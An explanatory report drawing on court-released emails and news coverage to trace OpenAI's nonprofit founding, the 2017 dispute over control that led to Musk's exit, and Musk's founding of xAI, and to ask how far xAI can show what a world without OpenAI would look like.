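# xAI's founding as a reaction to OpenAI, and what it can show about a world without OpenAI

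## What are OpenAI and xAI, and what is the comparison meant to show?

OpenAI and xAI are rival American artificial intelligence companies that share a founder, Elon Musk, who also runs the rocket company SpaceX and the car maker Tesla. Musk helped start OpenAI in December 2015 and left its board in 2018. In November 2022, OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, which sped up the present boom in AI. Musk founded xAI a little over three months later, in March 2023. xAI makes Grok, a family of language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to produce more of it) and the chatbot that runs on them. The two companies compete to build frontier models, which are among the most capable in existence when they are released.

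### OpenAI's founding purpose

The idea behind OpenAI appears in an email that Sam Altman, then head of the startup investor Y Combinator, sent to Musk on the evening of 25 May 2015. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it from the court record. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" under Y Combinator. A nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, and the researchers would still earn the sort of money a successful startup pays. The project would obey all regulation and push for it. Musk replied two hours later that this was probably worth a conversation.

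The argument depends almost entirely on its first step, that nobody can stop AI. If that is true, what matters is who builds it and how carefully, so one more careful team is a gain. If people could stop AI, or delay it by many years, one more strong team would be another competitor in the race to build it. Altman gave no reasons for his "almost definitely", and Musk did not ask for any in his reply.

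OpenAI also began partly as a reaction to another lab. Google was the obvious company to worry about, since it had bought DeepMind, a leading AI lab in London, the year before. In February 2016 Musk told Brockman, one of OpenAI's co-founders, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its winning would be "really bad news", according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

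These emails are better evidence of motive than anything the same people have said since, because they were written before anyone had a lawsuit to win. They still need careful reading, because they became public through litigation and OpenAI chose some of them for publication while Musk was suing it. Altman also wanted help from Musk, who was rich and openly afraid of AI, so he had a reason to make his case in terms Musk would like.

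Seven months later, on 8 December 2015, lawyers filed the project's certificate of incorporation in Delaware. The certificate, which OpenAI later attached to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's registry of charities, set up a nonprofit with no stock and therefore no shareholders. None of its income or assets may benefit a private person, and if it dissolves, what is left must go to another charity or to a government. Its specific purpose is to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology, and it "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", that is, to publish it for anyone to use. On 20 November, Musk had written to Altman that an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it would probably be better.

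OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015. Its goal was to advance AI "in the way that is most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", without needing to make money (OpenAI, 2015). Altman and Musk were co-chairs, the machine learning researcher Ilya Sutskever was research director, and Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, was chief technology officer. The founding team also included seven other engineers and scientists. The backers, among them Musk, Altman, the investor Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud business, pledged $1 billion. Musk proposed that figure because he thought $100 million would sound "hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and he offered to cover whatever the others did not. OpenAI had received about $133 million of the pledged money by 2021, according to its tax filings.

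In this report, a safety-motivated lab is an AI developer whose founders gave the safe development of AI as a main reason for founding it. The term refers only to the founders' stated reasons, so it applies even if the lab later abandoned that aim or behaved badly.

OpenAI passes, though not every founding document supports this. In June 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that safety should be "a first-class requirement", and Musk agreed to everything in the email. In November Altman planned a bylaw, to be mentioned in researchers' contracts, requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. The 2017 registration form includes the aim to "help the world build safe AI technology". An early web page, from when OpenAI had a staff of 60, described its mission as building "safe AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual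 work at least as well as people) and spreading the benefits widely. The mission statement in OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2023) still refers to AI that "safely benefits humanity".

However, the word "safe" does not appear in the certificate of incorporation, which is the document with legal force, or in the opening paragraphs that Musk and Altman drafted for the announcement three days before the launch. A related word did get into the press release, at least in the copy that Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, posted for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology. In that copy, AI should be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". On OpenAI's own site, the phrase is now just "as possible". The change may be only an edit, and one adverb is weak evidence in a text whose "whole point", as Musk told Altman, was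 to attract talent.

The drafts do contain a worry about power. In Musk's version, OpenAI would ensure that the power of AI was "not overly concentrated". In April 2016, a reporter asked Musk to respond to Mark Zuckerberg, who had called such fears hysterical. Musk wrote that it was wise to be cautious and to make sure that no one company or person controlled AI. "That is why we created OpenAI", he added. The founders were therefore using "safety" to mean at least two things: AI that does not do terrible damage, and AI that does not leave one firm in charge of everyone else. The difference matters for any comparison with xAI, because a new competitor might reduce the concentration of power while doing nothing to prevent terrible damage, or even making it more likely.

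The two aims were already in conflict within a month of the launch. In January 2016 a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court papers warned Musk that giving AI away openly might increase the danger. Musk forwarded the message, and Sutskever answered that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from the result, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing was the right policy for now because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied only "Yup". Both men thus treated openness as a means at the start and expected to give up some of it.

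Musk now says that OpenAI abandoned its purpose, and he sued over this in 2024. In late 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of its commercial arm, which it had created in 2019 to raise money from investors. Former employees and other critics made a similar charge to Musk's in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, telling the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the plan would threaten OpenAI's charitable purpose and breach its certificate of incorporation.

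OpenAI's final restructuring differed somewhat from its proposal. In October 2025 the commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose, and the nonprofit kept the right to appoint and remove its directors. Under the agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) reached with OpenAI, the company's board may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. These terms may not restrain the company much, since by April 2026 all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board. But they are hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing of the original purpose remains in OpenAI's formal commitments.

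### xAI's changes of owner and name

xAI is less than four years old and has already had several corporate forms.

- 9 March 2023: Musk incorporates xAI in Nevada, as a public benefit corporation. The company drops that status by May 2024.
- 12 July 2023: Musk announces the company, with a founding team of eleven researchers. He promises an AI that will be "maximally truth-seeking".
- 4 November 2023: xAI unveils the first Grok, which is built into X, the social network formerly called Twitter.
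- 28 March 2025: xAI buys the parent company of X, which Musk already controls.
- 2 February 2026: SpaceX buys xAI. Fortune (2026) gives the reported value of the combined company as $1.25 trillion.
- 12 June 2026: SpaceX lists on the stock market and raises $75 billion.
- July 2026: xAI becomes SpaceXAI.
- October 2026: SpaceXAI becomes SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) connects the change with President Trump's push to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

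It is simplest to go on calling the company xAI, the name it bore for its first three years.

Musk stayed in charge through all of this. SpaceX accounted for both mergers as deals between businesses under common control in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public. It expected Musk to hold about 82.4% of the votes after the sale. OpenAI's founders, by contrast, had started with a nonprofit, which nobody could own.

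The people under Musk did change. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) covers a complaint to the US securities regulator from SOC Investment Group, which advises union pension funds and often criticizes SpaceX. The group objected that SpaceX had not told investors that most of xAI's co-founders left between February and late March 2026, or that Musk had posted that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". Anyone comparing xAI with OpenAI therefore has to say which xAI they mean. The startup that Musk announced in July 2023 had a team of well-known researchers and no product yet. In late 2026, xAI is a division of a listed rocket company, is combined with a social network, and has almost none of its founding team left.

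### Judging a lab by the world without it

To judge whether it was good that OpenAI existed, we have to compare the world with OpenAI to the world without it, though we can observe only one of them. Altman's email made the same kind of comparison. He argued that the world would be better off if his nonprofit developed AI than if Google developed it first, not that AI would be harmless in the nonprofit's hands.

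The same goes for any safety-motivated lab. If a lab publishes an excellent method for testing models when another lab was about to publish the same one, the world gains only a few months. If it releases a product too early, but a rival was going to release a worse one the following week, the harm is smaller than it looks. A lab can also behave better than all its competitors and still do harm, because its success draws them into the field sooner. Even a complete list of the good and bad things OpenAI has done would not show which of these happened.

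Suppose a baker opens a shop in a village and sells a loaf for $3. To work out how much they save, the villagers need to know what a loaf would cost this year if the baker had never come. They can't use last year's price, because flour was cheaper then and the old baker had not yet retired. The price they need is a counterfactual, which means what would have happened if some event had not taken place. They can't look it up, so they look at a second baker across the square, who charges $5, and conclude that the first one saves them $2 a loaf. They are using the second baker as a comparator. For AI labs, a comparator is a firm whose conduct people use to estimate what would have happened without the lab they are judging.

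The villagers' sum is right only if the second baker would charge $5 even without the first. But suppose he used to be her partner, left after a quarrel, and opened his shop to take her customers. Now his price depends partly on hers. Say he would have charged $4 without her, so the true saving is $1. If he went up to $5 because she already has everyone who wants cheap bread, the villagers count double the true saving. If he came down to $3.20 to keep up with her, they count only 20 cents and think her hardly worth having, even though she is the reason bread is cheap at both shops. He is a contaminated comparator, meaning that the thing people use him to judge has changed his own conduct. Without the quarrel, he might never have baked at all.

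A comparison can still be useful when one side has influenced the other. If a villager knows that the second baker cut his price because of the first, she knows that the saving is more than 20 cents. She needs to find out which way the influence ran and roughly how strong it was. That is harder with AI labs, because their effects have no single measure like the price of a loaf. People who ask what OpenAI changed may mean how soon powerful AI arrived, how carefully companies tested it, or how many companies ended up controlling it. A rival could be a fair guide to one of these but not to the others.

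xAI doesn't directly show what a world without OpenAI would look like, because Musk founded it after ChatGPT, in a market that OpenAI had done much to create, and by his own account largely because of what OpenAI had become. The comparison is appealing because Musk also helped found OpenAI and publicly shared the fears behind it. When he later started xAI, he made it a for-profit company under his own control, which might suggest that all the leading AI firms would be like this if nobody had tried to start a nonprofit.

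Other rivals present the same difficulty. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was founded by people who had left OpenAI. DeepMind is older than OpenAI, but OpenAI may have changed its behaviour even before the public had heard of OpenAI. On the morning of the launch in 2015, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI the next day. He asked whether he could raise each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year, and Brockman later recorded a rise of $100,000 for the founding team the day after the launch. What Altman had heard about DeepMind's plans was hearsay.

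## Why did Musk leave OpenAI?

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, after seven months of argument about how to pay for the computers OpenAI needed and who should control the company that bought them. He now says his co-founders misled him about keeping OpenAI a nonprofit. OpenAI says he left because it would not let him run it. Documents support both accounts. But in his last emails before leaving, Musk gave as his reason that he thought OpenAI was going to lose to Google, which fits neither account very well.

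OpenAI began releasing this correspondence within a week of Musk's first lawsuit, in a blog post that used his emails to show he had backed a for-profit, as Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI (2024) published a much larger selection that December, with a commentary. The court exhibits include many of the same emails, and the texts match almost word for word. OpenAI's commentary is less reliable than the emails and in places departs from them.

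### The case for a for-profit

Musk had doubts about the nonprofit before it existed. In November 2015 he told Altman that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. He was thinking about staff, and did not mention raising money. Altman planned to pay researchers a nonprofit salary plus stock in Y Combinator, and Musk thought this "muddies the alignment of incentives".

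Money became the issue when Sutskever decided that computing power mattered more than he had thought. In February 2016 he had told Musk that the field lacked key ideas, that these come from top people, and that massive clusters of machines matter less. By June 2017 he was telling Musk that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. Engineers had recently learned to make hundreds of processors work together on one experiment. Before that, Google's extra machines had only let it run more experiments at once, which was not a big enough advantage to stop a university lab from keeping up. Now a bigger cluster could run a bigger experiment, and the smallest cluster that could compete had grown by a factor of 10 to 100.

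On 12 July, Sutskever gave Musk and Brockman figures for the hardware he wanted. He argued that AI breakthroughs consistently come from models that take 7 to 10 days to train. If an experiment takes longer, researchers can't keep it all in their heads, and if it takes less time, they just use a bigger model. The speed of the hardware therefore limits what anyone can discover. OpenAI had 600 GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and he wanted 5,000 as soon as possible. He guessed that Google Brain, one of Google's AI labs, had about 100,000. The extra GPUs would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run over the next year. After that, spending would have to grow exponentially, but he believed that AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware".

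Donors could have paid for the 5,000 chips, since Musk alone was giving $5 million a quarter, but they could hardly have paid $10 billion. OpenAI (2025) reported to the court that all donors gave about $133 million through 2020, or about 1.3% of that amount. The argument for a for-profit therefore depended on Sutskever's forecast rather than on any bill OpenAI had to pay in 2017.

The forecast was roughly right about the scale of the money. By January 2023 Microsoft alone had agreed to invest $13 billion, the total of the deals that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers listed in Musk's lawsuit (Gonzalez Rogers (2026), in *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*). Sutskever was less accurate about robotics, which he expected in the same email to be "completely solved" within three years.

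Musk accepted the conclusion. On 13 July Brockman texted Shivon Zilis, Musk's employee and go-between with OpenAI, that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but "may not be the right one now". Eight days later Musk forwarded an article about China's AI plans and called it "Maybe another reason to change course". Brockman replied with a timetable: a nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit for research and hardware from 2018, and a government project at some unknown date. Musk wrote "This is the triggering event" on the night of 11 August, after OpenAI's program beat the world's best players that day at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2.

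OpenAI dated this agreement to late 2017 in its March 2024 account, but to summer 2017 in its December 2024 account. The emails fit the summer date better.

OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) quotes notes from a September call in which Musk asked how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and is legally a benefit corporation or an ordinary one. He would not shut down the nonprofit, which he thought should "still exist in some form". In this longer extract, the words about philanthropy describe the new company. Musk's lawyers later quoted only those words, and Gonzalez Rogers wrote that Musk had insisted throughout on OpenAI remaining a "philanthropic endeavor".

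Musk, Brockman and Sutskever all wanted more hardware and a company that could pay for it, but they fell out over who would be in charge. In the emails released from that summer, nobody argues that a for-profit would be less safe.

### The fight over control

On 28 August, Zilis described Brockman and Sutskever's position to Musk after talking with them over the weekend. She thought they would accept his having nearly full control at first if he gave the company five to ten hours a week, but would not accept his having more control while giving less time. She said they insisted on an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI, with a guarantee that power would spread out after two or three years. Musk replied seven minutes later that this was "very annoying" and that she should encourage them to go and start a company.

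The talks went on anyway. In a text of 4 September, one of the negotiators, almost certainly Brockman, described Musk as "fairly non-negotiable" about holding 50% to 60% of the shares. OpenAI's commentary attributes the message to Zilis, which would make it an admission from Musk's own side, but the line comes at the end of Brockman's answers to her questions. It is still good evidence of what Musk asked for, though it comes from someone bargaining against him.

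The other founders proposed equal shares, perhaps with more for anyone who put in cash, according to a 2026 TechCrunch report that AIChief reposted. Zilis counted more than 20 variations on the plan. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Musk was OpenAI's biggest backer and thought his stake should reflect that. OpenAI also says he spoke of needing $80 billion for a city on Mars, but the only evidence it offers is its own recollection.

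The best evidence about control is an email Musk sent on 13 September. He proposed that he would appoint four directors, while Sutskever, Brockman and Altman would in practice have one seat each. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He would have had four of the seven votes while only those seats were filled. He wanted the board to grow to 12 members, or 16 if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world", and on a board of 16 he would have had a quarter of the votes. In 2026 he similarly told the jury that his majority stake would quickly dilute as investors came in (Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026)).

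However, Musk also proposed that a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. Any two directors could therefore have blocked a newcomer. Musk would have had four, so his majority on the board could not have shrunk without his consent. The other founders could also have blocked newcomers, but that would have kept them in the minority.

Two days later, on Musk's instructions, his wealth manager, Jared Birchall, registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. The registration makes it unlikely that Musk was only considering other people's ideas about a for-profit, but it doesn't show how much control he would have accepted.

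On 20 September, Brockman and Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman with the subject "Honest Thoughts". They had been close to a final commitment the day before, but now thought they had made a mistake. They wrote that they had been careless about what control would mean for the world because it had seemed arrogant to plan for success.

Musk had told them he did not want to control the final AGI. But during the negotiations he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, while telling them that he hated being one. They took this as a sign that he would keep absolute control when the time came, whatever he currently intended. Musk had pointed out that they could always leave. They answered that once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter much more than any individual, so their leaving would not constrain him.

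Musk had helped found OpenAI out of fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". Brockman and Sutskever then used this fear against him. They shared it, and so thought it a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to. Their argument assumes only that nobody should have that option and that some other structure could remove it, so it doesn't depend on Musk being a bad person. Brockman and Sutskever wrote that they could create such a structure, but they did not describe one.

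They had doubts about Altman too. They praised him as a counterbalance to Musk who had stood his ground on long-term control, but said they had not been able to fully trust his judgement because they did not understand his "cost function", meaning what he was trying to achieve and what he would give up for it. They said his reasons for wanting the title of chief executive had changed, and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it connected to his political goals. In its commentary, OpenAI quotes the email's warm words to Musk and its criticism of him but leaves out the passage about Altman, although it prints the whole email underneath.

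They also admitted that the prospect of financial returns in two or three years had driven their decisions and was why they had not pushed on control. Brockman's private notes from that month support this. "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" he wrote, in a passage that Gonzalez Rogers quotes, and he counted "the economics" among the things that Musk's terms would ruin. So the refusal seems to have come from both principle and self-interest, but the documents don't show how much each mattered.

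"This is the final straw," Musk replied nine minutes later. He told Brockman and Sutskever that they could do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay". Otherwise, he said, he was a fool giving them free money to create a startup. They had asked to meet that day to talk it through, so Musk was the one who ended the discussions, though he did so because they would not accept his terms.

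OpenAI's copy gives the same time, 2:17 in the afternoon, for all three replies to the email. In the exhibits, Musk sent a second message at 3:08, withdrawing his earlier offer, and Altman didn't answer until the next morning: "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" That makes Altman's reply less of a reflex, which matters because Musk treats it as a false assurance in his lawsuit. In a phrase about an agreement not to recruit each other's staff, OpenAI's copy also has "even" where the exhibits have "given", but this doesn't change the argument.

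### What Musk gave

Musk's regular donations ended with the negotiations. He had been giving $5 million a quarter and paying the rent on OpenAI's offices. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, quotes an email from Birchall about a quarterly payment that "was ready to go out" when Birchall heard what Musk had told Brockman and Sutskever. In its March 2024 account, OpenAI complained that Musk withheld money in the middle of the talks and that the investor Reid Hoffman covered salaries and running costs. In testimony that Gonzalez Rogers cites, Musk explained that he had begun to suspect he was being "swindled".

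After leaving the board, Musk kept paying the rent until September 2020, which came to just under $10 million. The most reliable total for all his gifts is about $38 million, including $12.7 million of rent. Gonzalez Rogers gives that figure, and Musk confirmed it under oath. The remaining $25 million or so equals five quarterly payments of $5 million, so he can't have given that amount in every quarter of 2016 and 2017. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025) gives "over $44 million", but that figure comes from a ruling made before the two sides had exchanged evidence. In 2023, Musk posted that he had given $100 million.

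Musk's $38 million made up a little under 30% of the donations OpenAI received from 2016 to 2020. His share was much larger early on. According to Brockman's notes, Musk complained in November 2017 that he had not expected to provide 70% of the cash contributions, and that other famous backers listed on the website had given nothing.

### Tesla, and the exit

With the for-profit no longer an option, Musk wanted guarantees. In early October, by OpenAI's account, Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever that they should commit to the nonprofit by giving Musk two more board seats, promising not to quit for some time, and agreeing not to poach staff. They never accepted. They doubted that a nonprofit could raise enough money, and feared that Musk could start a competitor while they were stuck in it.

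Musk then began to press for a merger with Tesla. Brockman's notes of 6 November 2017, which OpenAI published in extracts, already put "the b-corp" (the founders' name for a benefit corporation) first, the nonprofit second and Tesla last. OpenAI's staff did not want to work at Tesla. Brockman and Sutskever had also pointed out in September that Tesla has a duty to its shareholders, which is not part of OpenAI's mission. And because Musk ran Tesla, a merger would have given him much of the control they had just refused him.

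Altman was exploring another option, an initial coin offering (a sale of newly created digital tokens to the public) to raise $10 billion. OpenAI says that Musk agreed to it in mid-January 2018. On 21 January Altman warned him that members of the safety team had many concerns, and by the end of the month Musk had rejected the idea as a threat to OpenAI's credibility.

The decisive exchange began on 31 January, when Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher whom Musk had hired away to Tesla, sent him a chart of paper submissions to a leading AI conference. Google had 83, and the top universities had 20 to 30 each. Forty-two minutes later, Musk wrote to the other founders that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that he would cut his involvement to near zero unless they fixed things. Brockman objected that the chart was a poor measure of OpenAI's work because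 OpenAI did not encourage its staff to write papers.

Late that night Karpathy gave Musk the full argument for Tesla. He said DeepMind might now cost half a billion dollars a year, which Google's parent company could easily afford with annual profits of about $20 billion. OpenAI was burning cash and could not reach that scale. Publishing its research openly might make things worse, since Google could copy any advance and apply it with far more computers. Becoming a for-profit might bring in investment, but building a product would distract from research, and investors might push OpenAI in the wrong direction. Tesla already had cars, factories and an onboard computer. If OpenAI helped it achieve full self-driving in two or three years, Tesla could sell far more vehicles and become OpenAI's "cash cow".

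Musk forwarded this to Brockman and Sutskever before four in the morning, adding that Karpathy was "exactly right". He wrote that Tesla was the only path with any hope of matching Google, and that even then the chance was small. Gonzalez Rogers attributes the "cash cow" phrase to Musk and places it in the 2017 talks, but Karpathy wrote it in 2018. OpenAI's summary mistakenly says that Musk predicted on 31 January that OpenAI would fail unless it merged into Tesla. His email that day named two paths, a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of Tesla's AI work, and added "Perhaps both simultaneously". He did not narrow them to Tesla until the next morning.

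Karpathy's argument was weak because he underestimated investors' interest in OpenAI. He saw nothing besides Tesla that might reach Google's level of funding within a decade. But Brockman had told Musk that same evening that people had a "very large appetite" for investing in OpenAI, and Altman was already working on a way to let them. Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in July 2019.

Musk said goodbye to the staff on 20 February 2018. OpenAI says he encouraged them to pursue the billions they thought they could raise, and told them he would work on advanced AI at Tesla instead. Gonzalez Rogers dates his resignation from the board to 20 February and OpenAI dates it to the 21st, but on 25 March Zilis told Musk that he was still technically a director. She suggested that he send Altman a one-line resignation effective 20 February.

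### Was Musk misled, or refused control?

Musk alleges that Altman and Brockman promised him a nonprofit while secretly planning a for-profit. His lawyer Marc Toberoff called these "knowingly false assurances" in a statement to Bloomberg Government (*OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*). The assurances certainly exist. Altman's message of 21 September is one. The next day, Zilis reported that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue with the nonprofit, and in January Brockman listed "Try our best to remain a non-profit" among OpenAI's priorities.

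The evidence that they were false comes mainly from Brockman's journal. After breakfast with Sutskever on 6 November, he wrote that "we truly want the b-corp" and that they could not tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they became a benefit corporation three months later "then it was a lie". Gonzalez Rogers thought a jury could read this as an intention to deceive. But it could equally be a decision not to make a promise they might break. The next line in OpenAI's longer extract supports the second reading, because in it Brockman wrote that they had to say they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went.

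In another line, which is harder to explain away, Brockman expected Musk's story to be, "correctly", that "we weren't honest with him in the end" about still wanting a for-profit without him. OpenAI answers that Musk and his staff knew what Brockman and Sutskever preferred, and that nobody told Musk the two had accepted his terms when they hadn't. This claim is narrower than saying nobody misled him. OpenAI also concedes that it privately considered removing him from the board that November.

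The documentary evidence about September 2017 favors OpenAI's account, which Altman repeated under oath (Hairsine (2026), in *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*). Musk's board plan and the company he registered show that he sought control and was ready to lead a for-profit. Musk told the jury that the others had "gone back on what they had agreed" and wanted as much of the company as possible for themselves. This is partly fair, because Brockman and Sutskever did change their minds at the last moment. But it is a complaint about who would own a for-profit, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that he only ever wanted a nonprofit.

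Neither account explains well why Musk left in February 2018. Five months had passed since the fight over control, and he had stayed on the board. In his emails of 31 January and 1 February, he wrote that OpenAI would fail without far more money, a warning he repeated to its founders in December 2018. The emails did not ask for a majority stake or accuse anyone of lying. The dispute over control had already led him to stop his regular donations and withdraw most of his attention, and it may be why Tesla was the only remedy he trusted. But he said he was leaving because OpenAI could not win.

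If anyone misled Musk, it probably influenced his decision to keep paying OpenAI's rent more than his decision to leave. He testified that he already suspected in 2017 that he was being tricked, so it is hard to argue that he resigned because he discovered it later. The jury found against him in 2026, as OpenAI notes on its page about the dispute.

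## Why did Musk found xAI?

Musk founded xAI five years after leaving OpenAI's board and three months after ChatGPT made OpenAI famous. He has said he wanted to make AI safe and offer an alternative to OpenAI and Google. But OpenAI (2025) alleged in its counterclaims against him that Musk "could not tolerate seeing such success" at an organization he had abandoned, so he set out to bring it down and build a competitor "for Elon Musk". The record of those months supports parts of both accounts.

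### From the "bait and switch" text to a new company

The quarrel had started again before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Earlier that year, Musk heard that Microsoft was going to put $10 billion into OpenAI. "I was disturbed to see OpenAI with a $20B valuation," he texted Altman, in messages Lopatto (2026) dates to October, and called it "a bait and switch". He wrote that he had provided "almost all the seed, A and B round funding", meaning the first rounds of investment in a startup. At the trial he said that nobody donates money on that scale, according to *What's going on here this is a bait and switch* (2026).

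Altman replied, "I agree this feels bad", and reminded Musk that he had turned down equity when OpenAI set up its for-profit arm. Musk's "almost all" was an exaggeration, even allowing for his larger share of the donations in the early years. He was objecting that a charity had turned commercial, but he also used an investor's terms, as if he had bought a stake, which is odd for a donor. The text doesn't show whether the commercial turn or his lack of a stake bothered him more.

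Musk liked ChatGPT at first. Within days of its release, he told Altman it was "scary good" and complained that the news media were hardly covering it (Fortune, *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called 'TruthGPT'*, 2023). His tone changed within about two weeks. After Altman complained that users were coaxing racist and sexist answers out of the chatbot and then taking offense at them, Musk replied on 16 December that training AI to be "woke", which he equated with lying, was "deadly" (Prakash, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls Elon Musk a 'jerk'*, 2023).

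Musk also had data for training a chatbot. He had bought Twitter that autumn, and its users had written more than a trillion posts. He told his biographer that he had realized their value for AI only after the purchase. In January 2023 he held meetings about charging other companies for the posts, which would also make it harder for Google and Microsoft to train on them (Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*).

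On 17 February Musk publicly complained that he had intended OpenAI to be an open-source nonprofit that would act as a counterweight to Google, but that it was now a "closed source, maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft". The same day, he posted "What we need is TruthGPT", as gHacks' *Elon Musk's latest project* shows.

Musk was right that OpenAI had become more closed, but he had agreed in 2016 that it would. His description of it as "maximum-profit" was technically wrong, because OpenAI capped its investors' returns and reserved anything above the cap for the nonprofit. Altman denied that Microsoft controlled OpenAI and said it did not even have a seat on the board. That was true, but Microsoft still had a good deal of influence because it supplied OpenAI with money and computers.

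Altman texted Musk the next day. Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026) prints the exchange from the court record. Altman called Musk his hero, said the public attacks hurt, and argued that OpenAI had made sure neither Google nor anyone else was on a path to "unilateral control over AGI". Musk apologized for any hurt but wrote that "the fate of civilization is at stake". Altman agreed, asked what OpenAI should do differently, and said it wasn't clear to him how attacks on Twitter helped. The published exchange contains no reply from Musk.

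The two also met some time that month. According to Isaacson, Musk summoned Altman to Twitter, told him to bring OpenAI's founding documents, and challenged him to justify turning a charity into a business. Altman said it was all legal and that he held no shares. He offered Musk some, and Musk declined.

By then Musk was already planning a competitor. Shivon Zilis, his former go-between with OpenAI, had sat on its board since 2020 and given birth to his twins in 2021. In February 2023 she texted a friend that she had to resign because Musk's "effort" was now well known (quoted in part in ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*). In other texts she said that when "the father of your babies" starts a competitor and plans to recruit from OpenAI, "there is nothing to be done". She was "bummed" because the board seat had let her keep contributing while raising children. Asked in court whether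 her loyalties were divided, she said her allegiance was to "the best outcome for AI for humanity" (Hinchliffe (2026), in *Shivon Zilis was caught between Elon Musk, OpenAI, and motherhood*).

OpenAI alleges that Zilis knew about Musk's plan before the public did, while she was still a director. Her texts don't show how long she had known, but they do show that the plan existed in February, which is a problem for OpenAI's account of why Musk acted. Its counterclaims list the triumph of GPT-4, which it released on 14 March, among the successes that Musk could not stand. But Musk had registered xAI five days before that release, so GPT-4 came too late to provoke him into founding the company, although ChatGPT could have done so.

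### The pause letter and "TruthGPT"

Later in March, Musk signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He did not disclose that he had just started an AI company.

Accounts differ on whether Musk signed the letter before or after xAI was incorporated. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* puts the signature shortly before the incorporation, and *Elon Musk launches new AI company to rival OpenAI* (Capelouto, 2023) dates the company's paperwork to April. But Fortune reported that Nevada's website gives 9 March. The letter names GPT-4, which was released after that date, as its threshold, so Musk already owned a competitor when he signed.

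A pause at that threshold would have held back OpenAI, which had the strongest model, but would barely have affected xAI, which had none. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk why he had kept quiet about xAI. Musk answered that he had signed "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signatories. He had said in his deposition that he signed because "it seemed like a good idea" and he wanted labs to put safety first, according to *Musk bashes OpenAI in deposition, saying 'nobody committed suicide because of Grok'*.

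Musk's signature is weak evidence of his motives. He had been warning about AI for a decade, and someone who sincerely wanted a pause would have signed as readily as someone who wanted time to catch up. His failure to disclose that he stood to gain from the letter is harder to excuse, because its readers would have wanted to know, whether or not it bound anyone.

Musk announced his plans on Fox News on 17 April, in an interview with Tucker Carlson. He accused OpenAI of "training the AI to lie", as Gizmodo reported, and said he would start something called TruthGPT. According to the newsletter Botified, Musk described two heavyweights, Microsoft with OpenAI and Google with DeepMind, and Carlson said the world seemed to need a "third option", a phrase often credited to Musk. Musk agreed and said he would create one. Even at his most hostile to OpenAI, he was also complaining about Google.

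That same month, according to Isaacson, Musk gave his new team three goals: to build an assistant that writes computer code, then a politically neutral chatbot to compete with OpenAI's GPT models, and finally an AGI that could reason and pursue truth. OpenAI already sold a coding assistant and had made chatbots famous, so only the third goal was distinctively Musk's.

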